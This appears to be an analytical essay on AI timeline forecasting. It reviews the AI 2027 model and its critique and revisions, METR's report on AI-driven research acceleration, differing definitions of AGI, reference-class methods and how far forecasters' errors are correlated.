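Epoch AI's direct approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, replaces the brain with scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how well a language model will perform from the computation used to train it. Such a model assigns probabilities to the next word, and its error is how much worse it predicts human writing than a perfect predictor would. Call the error D, measured in natural-log units per word. It also determines how long an ideal judge would need to tell the model's writing from a person's. Each word of human text adds D, on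 average, to the log odds that a person wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 99% sure needs log odds of ln 99, or 4.6, so

words needed ≈ 4.6/D.

If D is 0.001, the judge needs about 4,600 words, roughly the length of a short scientific paper, to tell the model from a scientist. A model that could pass for a scientist over that length could presumably write the paper, so the computation needed to make D that small is an estimate of how much such a model needs. In the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, D is roughly proportional to computation to the power −0.15. Fooling the judge for ten times as long therefore requires about 4.6 million times as much computation, or about ten years of growth if computation increases 4.5-fold each year.

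Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper limit, because an AI system might do useful research long before it could fool an ideal judge. Their method uses evidence about actual AI systems, unlike Cotra's comparisons with kidneys and leaves. But it assumes that scaling laws hold far beyond the models researchers fitted them to, and that skill at imitating text is a good guide to skill at research.

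Epoch AI's *AI 2030* extends trends in computation, investment, data and energy to 2030 and describes what AI could do if they continue, without estimating how much computation transformative AI would need. Its projections are easier to check, but they don't include a date for transformative AI. The AI Futures Project still forecasts dates. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it keeps effective computation from Cotra's method but uses METR's time horizons instead of the brain to estimate how much is needed.

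## The AI 2027 timelines model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project's best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how an American company might automate its own coding in early 2027 and build superintelligence by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when the remaining probability is spread over decades.

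### Extending a trend to a superhuman coder

To support the scenario's dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

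The simpler method in the AI 2027 timelines model extends METR's time-horizon trend. In March 2025 the best public model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought 10 years, mainly because METR's tasks are easier than real work. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months of 2019–25 and the 3.5 months since 2024.

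They were unsure whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take longer. He and Jurkovic argued that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the wait for n doublings is

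4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

In working hours, 1.5 months is about 1,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or 10 doublings, and 10 years is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes.

| Start | Horizon needed | Wait with constant doubling time | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
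| 15 billionths of a second | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic's program repeatedly drew random values for most of these inputs. It added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release, and shortened the timeline further because AI would help with AI research in the meantime.

Their second and preferred method starts from the date when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, about the level of the best human. It then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between a benchmark and a real job, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and Jurkovic's to about 33. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates, which add up to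 about 75 months.

| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After adjusting for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### The critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which mainly criticized the accelerating curve. Under the curve's formula, the wait can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings remain, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 from any starting point. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the full program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still 2026.

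As titotal acknowledged, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years. But Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason for choosing this one, and they had fixed the 10% at a single value even though it was among the most influential numbers in the model. The table shows that this number matters more than the 80-fold disagreement about the horizon needed.

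titotal also ran the speed-up formula backwards. It implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. There turned out to be a bug in the code. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when superhuman coders arrive. The forecasters had meant the extra speed, 0.1 today and 7.5 at the end, to grow exponentially. Halfway there, research should be

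1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) = 1.87 times as fast.

The program left out the step of subtracting 1 and adding it back, which gave

1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06.

Lifland and Jurkovic later estimated that this moved the median by about nine months. It also explains at least part of the strange result for 2022, because the intended formula never falls below 1 and so can't imply that researchers without AI worked more slowly than their normal pace.

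The write-up of the RE-Bench method showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the program didn't use it. Each forecaster had set the date for reaching a score of 1.5 by judgement, and Lifland said the curve had only informed his estimate.

titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring certain points:

| Assumption | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
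|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's median inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slow acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

The two fastest curves have already proved wrong, since METR's latest figure is about a week. Jurkovic had given one of them a 40% chance. The other four are still possible.

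Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the errors and promised to fix most of them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that nobody had published a better model. At first they wrote that the critique would not move their median much, but Lifland later edited this to say it plausibly would. He had already revised the model in May, and his medians moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The new version still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

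A third-party review, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but objected that it demanded too close a fit to past data in several places. That may be true of individual curves, but the objection doesn't apply to the bug or to the missing uncertainty about the 10%, which Lifland's May version added.

### The wrong graph

The scenario's website also had a graph of time horizons, with a line that rose steeply through the data into 2027 but hadn't come from the model. In the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, though the model used 10%. One data point was twice as high as it should have been, and the two earliest AI models were missing. Lifland told titotal that the line was "meant to give a rough sense" of the forecast, but Kokotajlo and Alexander had plotted new AI systems against it and called the match weak evidence for their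 prediction. After comparing the line with runs of the model, Lifland agreed that it was not representative.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken line on the graph. Someone who trusted the graph would have thought the forecast was failing when it was on track. The typical run reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, so METR's recent figure of about one week, on a new set of tasks, suggests that horizons have since fallen behind that run.

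### Later dates, then earlier ones

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Moved by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. This is a somewhat lower bar than a superhuman coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar, roughly the point at which the company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs.

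In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By then METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI tools.

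The February grading found that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Software benchmarks had lagged most visibly. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. AI's speed-up of AI software research was behind the scenario, mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of that speed-up for early 2025.

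The scenario's timetable allows 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take about 32 months and end in December 2027. The scenario's year of rapid progress would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. These dates depend on how the 15 predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, and averaging the predictions individually gave 75% to 84%. The group reasonably preferred categories because seven of the predictions were about computing power, but the end date would be May 2027 at 84% and April 2028 at 58%.

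Three months after the December model, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier. The December model relied on time horizons, and the longest measured horizon had more than doubled between January and March, so the forecast was bound to change.

By August the group put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. Revenue had kept growing quickly, but part of the rise reflects a change in what the forecasters were measuring. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly, and the late-2025 computing figures, where it had done fairly well.

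### The coding-uplift formula

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published that August, added coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies) and the leading AI company's revenue as alternatives to time horizons. The forecasters had come to think that nobody could say what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. This uncertainty was a large part of titotal's complaint.

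An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the part above 1. If that part doubles every D months, the wait is

months = D × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(uplift today − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at full automation, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that puts full automation in May 2028.

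| Uplift today | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 5 months | 28 months | December 2028 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 19 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |

The formula is less sensitive to the finishing line than the time-horizon method. Raising the uplift needed from 20 to 32, the figure from the group's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. In the 2025 model, switching between Jurkovic's and Lifland's finishing lines changed the forecast by 28 months when the doubling time was constant.

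Current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which would make the figure for coding alone somewhat higher. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 was a judgement based on all of these.

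The doubling time has the same weakness. Steady exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect it much, but growing enthusiasm would make it look shorter than it is. Anthropic's surveys had gone from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, which staff were using by April, was ahead of Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

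### Do three methods agree independently?

Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods "independently" gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs before working out what dates they implied, and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. Extending the scenario at 60% to 75% of its pace also gave similar dates, from mid-2027 to early 2028.

The agreement among the three methods is weak evidence because they all rely on the same projection of computing power and AI-assisted research. Each method estimates how much effective computation an Automated Coder needs, and the model uses the projection to turn that amount into a date. An error in the projection therefore affects all three equally. Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, described the underlying data as rough and noted that nobody had updated them since December.

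Fast growth also brings the forecast dates closer together. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, 10.7 times a year, two methods whose estimates of the computation needed differ tenfold will give dates only about a year apart, so forecasters could seem to agree about the date while disagreeing considerably about the computation.

One person chose the inputs to all three methods while already holding a view about the answer. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland, however, looked at the simple uplift model's output before setting his inputs for it.

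Different people have got different dates from the same method, so who chose the inputs seems to matter more than which method they used. In 2025 the benchmarks-and-gaps method gave 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart, though Lifland had deliberately moved his later than the model's output.

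If each of the three methods has a typical error of 18 months and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 10 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, as errors in US economists' growth forecasts do, the average has a typical error of about 17 months, hardly better than using one method.

### METR's report and the November forecast

On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The update put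 Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas three months earlier the group had thought reality was behind it.

The August model had badly underestimated this speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, it gave less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. The forecasters had also written in August that they felt "somewhat more confident". If METR is right, their model was overconfident, and its three methods, which had agreed with each other, all erred in the same direction.

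All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive work would arrive before 2028. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff's own reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from using only the August model's runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

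That last method uses a model that has just failed and relies on the few runs that happened to match. The forecasters tried to work out why the model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusions, and they published the changed forecast before finishing the post-mortem because they thought the matter urgent. The result also depends heavily on the central figure of 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

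Outsiders can't check METR's estimate either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further.

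Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but two weeks later he argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were updating too quickly. One of his objections is that Anthropic may have been running more experiments. METR ruled out larger training runs as a big part of the explanation, but not more computing power for experiments. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by 1.24 times, which on a logarithmic scale is about a third of the doubling METR found. Anthropic would also have good reason to run more experiments, because researchers who get more done with AI can make use of them.

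Tadepalli's other main objection is to the uplift figures. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast in October. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubted its researchers would accept that. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli estimated that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

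With the same doubling time of five months, the uplift formula puts full automation about four months away, in March 2027, if the uplift is 12, and 30 months away, in spring 2029, if it is 1.3. Both figures are imperfect inputs because they concern research as a whole, not only coding. OpenAI's figure also understates the total benefit because its question compared new AI with slightly older AI. The true value could still lie almost anywhere between the two, and the formula can't narrow the range.

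Tadepalli also argues that METR's evidence covers only AI research. Even if AI takes over that work, it may need data from other fields, which takes longer to collect, before it can outdo experts in everything. This objection counts against the forecast for AI that outperforms all experts more than against the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

Evidence from inside companies is also mixed. Naam compared the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in the AI 2027 scenario with the length measured on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. The scenario's figure was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. These results don't refute METR, since AI could speed up research a great deal by doing very many short tasks, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that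 AI will soon do research without humans.

### Allowing for mistakes and for slowdowns

Lifland has usually moved his dates later than his models' output to allow for mistakes he hasn't found. In April 2025 his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder but he published 2030, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He then made a smaller adjustment of the same kind. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60%. Kokotajlo kept the model's date almost unchanged and narrowed his range slightly, because his methods gave similar results.

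If METR is right, the unknown error was in the other direction, and moving the dates later made the August forecasts worse. Similarly, in 2026, people who expected pollsters to repeat their last three misses were wrong. An allowance for unknown errors should widen the range on both sides unless there is a particular reason to expect the error on one side.

The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This had been unclear, because the group's supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had left them out. In August they settled on forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible. Readers who want a real-world forecast therefore have to adjust for the chance of a slowdown themselves. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a long pause would lower Kokotajlo's 50% chance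 of an Automated Coder by November 2027 to about 38%.

The condition makes sense for a group that wants governments to slow AI down, because it separates what is possible from what people will choose. But it also gives the forecasters a way to avoid being proved wrong. If a long pause comes before the end of 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether their dates were right, and if a short one comes, they and their critics will have to agree on whether it counts.

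## What the record implies for forecasting transformative AI

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A month later the investor Nathan Benaich ended the *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027", also without a definition, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The economist William Nordhaus thinks AGI could take more than a hundred years, according to Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. These views differ partly because people mean different things by AGI and partly because they expect different things to happen.

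### Disagreements and definitions

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. Earlier in 2026, he expected it in three to five. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

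Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. By November 2026 he had raised them to a provisional 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI only has to manage the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Legg expected full AGI, which could do exceptional things such as develop new scientific theories, three to six years later, at roughly 2030 to 2034. Full AGI is closer to what Hassabis means by AGI, and Hassabis expects it by the end of 2029, slightly before Legg's range.

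Legg's test for minimal AGI also takes time, because teams with full access to the system would have to search for months without finding a weak point. A system finished in December 2027 couldn't pass until well into 2028, so people betting on the forecast should first agree whether it refers to the date a system is finished or the date it passes.

Forecasters on Metaculus use a definition of human-like AI that requires a single system to withstand questions designed to expose it as a machine, show expertise in many fields and have the physical skill to assemble a car from instructions. Their expected date moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, instead asks when AI will change the world dramatically. The Princeton computer scientists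 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such effects to take decades, though Narayanan gives no single year in *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% chance by 2028, later raised to a provisional 65% |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
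| Metaculus (2023) | One system with expert knowledge, robotic skill and convincing conversation | October 2031 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | AI that can do all remote work | Median about 2045 |
| Erdil | US economic growth above 5% a year | Median 2055 to 2060 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects on the economy and society | Over decades |

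Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, appears twice. The later date comes from *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. The two dates are 10 to 15 years apart, and since both are his, most of that gap must come from the definitions.

Forecasters can disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In *AI Timelines*, from 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, although each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. That 36-year gap is more than twice as large as any gap in the table caused by differing definitions. It has since narrowed, as Erdil's dates have moved earlier and Kokotajlo's later.

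Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Walkers in the valley can see it clearly and plan for it, but once inside they can't say at which step they entered. The term was more useful to forecasters when everyone agreed that AGI was far away. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already counted as AGI.

### The dispute over past cases

Forecasters who agree on a definition still have to choose a reference class, and there are no earlier arrivals of AGI to count. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to work out what someone should believe who knew almost nothing about AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined a forecaster who knows that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a workshop founded the field, and that they have not succeeded. Each year is a trial with an unknown chance of success. If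 the forecaster gave the first year a chance of 1/m, then after n years of failure the chance of success within the next k years is

k/(n + k + m − 1).

The answer depends heavily on m. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for such problems, sets m at 2, but this would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years. Davidson looked instead at how often people had achieved other ambitious goals, including building technologies that a serious field was pursuing and resolving famous mathematical conjectures. He put m between 100 and 1,000 and favoured 300. Researchers had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020, so with m at 300 the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or about 4%. The chance is 9% if m is 100 and 1.5% if m is 1,000.

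He then counted trials by research effort and computing power, which grow much faster than the number of years elapsed. This raised his central estimate to 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

The best argument for this method is that it shows how much other evidence a forecaster needs. With m at 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 is now 2.6%, or odds of about 1 to 37. Someone who thinks AGI is more likely than not by then must believe that today's evidence is at least 37 times as likely if AGI arrives in that period as if it doesn't. The main reply is that such evidence now exists, because AI systems finish week-long software tasks and settle famous mathematical problems. Davidson deliberately left out all such evidence, so his figures were only a starting point for a forecast.

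Economic history points to earlier dates. World output took thousands of years to double in early farming times and less than twenty years in the decades after 1950. If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, as in the accelerating curve of the AI 2027 model. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a curve of this general kind, with random shocks, to estimates of world output over 12,000 years. In his model, the median date for output to become infinite was 2047.

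A serious argument supports the curve, although nobody expects infinite output. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a growing economy could pay for ever more artificial workers.

The counterargument is that growth stopped accelerating half a century ago, and Roodman himself found that recent growth had been slower than his model predicted. A similar curve has also failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fitted two thousand years of data, but population growth began to slow within about a decade, and on that date there were a little over 8 billion people.

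Extrapolating AI's own trends has the best recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts underestimated progress.

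Erdil's objection is that forecasters have to decide which trend to extend, and no benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work. He chose Nvidia's revenue, as a measure of what people will pay for AI, and estimated how large it would have to be. US jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives about $30 trillion, which he cut to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. The date then depends on the shape of the curve:

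| Trend | Wait from April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue keeps growing at the same percentage rate | 7 to 8 years |
| Its growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling | About 20 years |
| Its revenue rises by the same amount every year | Centuries |
| Workers' share of US income keeps following its trend | A century or more |

Erdil preferred the second line because rapid growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, adjusted for inflation.

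Nvidia's growth has not slowed so far. When Erdil wrote, its annual revenue was rising by about $80 billion a year. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that its latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year before. That is $463 billion at an annual rate, up about $230 billion in a year, and 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. If revenue keeps doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in 2032, as in Erdil's fastest projection. If each doubling takes about 43% longer than the one before, it will do so around 2040. The dot-com boom lasted ten years before it slowed, though, so Erdil's comparison with it still has some force.

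Some people conclude that no reference class fits transformative AI. Davidson's method, Roodman's curve and Erdil's revenue trend give very different answers, so a forecaster can pick whichever supports a view they already hold. Yudkowsky, for example, doubted that anyone could use a trend in computing power to predict the date. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail there.

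A forecaster who rejects every reference class still has to give a probability or act as if there were one. Intuition about how fast technology moves also comes from past cases, but nobody can inspect them. The earlier misses suggest using several classes together. Pollsters relied on recent elections, IHME on 13 places where COVID-19 peaked early, and a central bank on a model that left out the 1970s. Each used a reference class that was convenient but too narrow. Ord suggests averaging the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which keeps their disagreement in the result.

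### Test scores and effects on the world

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, so forecasting test scores is only part of forecasting it. Todd finds that almost everyone was too cautious about scores. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

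AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows the same contrast. By September, five of its eleven forecasts had settled. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent public predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

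Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses Narayanan and Kapoor's view that effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades", and its subtitle raises the question of whether AGI can be developed in an ivory tower. Erdil also argues from the cost of running AI, assuming that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the human brains it replaces. If present trends in the price of computation continue for 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second, around ten times his estimate for all the brains in the world. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, about one two-thousandth of that estimate. He also calculated that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, and that this had not risen since ChatGPT came out, though the models had become much more capable.

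AI companies' revenue has since grown faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. The AI 2027 scenario projected $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

These figures are consistent with the lack of an effect on GDP. A hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of world output, and even if it doubled every year it would take about six years to reach 5%. GDP is therefore a poor early warning. Revenue is a better one, and it is closer to the effects that matter than benchmark scores are.

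### How independent are the forecasts?

Many AI forecasts share the same few inputs. The AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel both use METR's time horizons, and Cotra, who forecasts those time horizons, works at METR. Several forecasters get their computing power figures from Epoch AI. Hassabis and Legg work at the same company and can see the same unreleased models, so their agreement that AGI is close is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. Nobody can measure how correlated the errors in the long-range forecasts are, because none of those forecasts has resolved.

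The short-range questions provide some evidence of shared error. Superforecasters, members of the public and AI experts have different backgrounds, but in Todd's review all three groups, on average, expected slower progress than occurred. Mathematics is the clearest case. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of it happening that year, according to Alexander. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it.

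There is less evidence that forecasters copy one another than that they share errors. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil know one another's arguments well, yet their median timelines in 2023 differed by up to a factor of ten. Erdil wrote that many of his colleagues at Epoch AI expected AGI much sooner than he did. Strong social pressure should have brought their forecasts closer together.

People also disagree about which way any pressure biases forecasts. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* once thought forecasters chose early dates because they wanted to live to see AGI, but later decided that the bias ran the other way. The reader also found it "actively misleading" to discount forecasts by guessing at motives, and better to go by a forecaster's arguments and track record.

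Forecasts with very different dates can still share an error. If METR's time horizons overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, everyone who relies on them will predict dates that are too early. A forecast based on different data, such as Erdil's, which uses revenue, adds more than another extrapolation of time horizons under new assumptions.

### Short questions and long ones

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were often about geopolitics and mostly resolved within about a year. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes superforecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

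Forecasts old enough to score provide better evidence. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage at short range.

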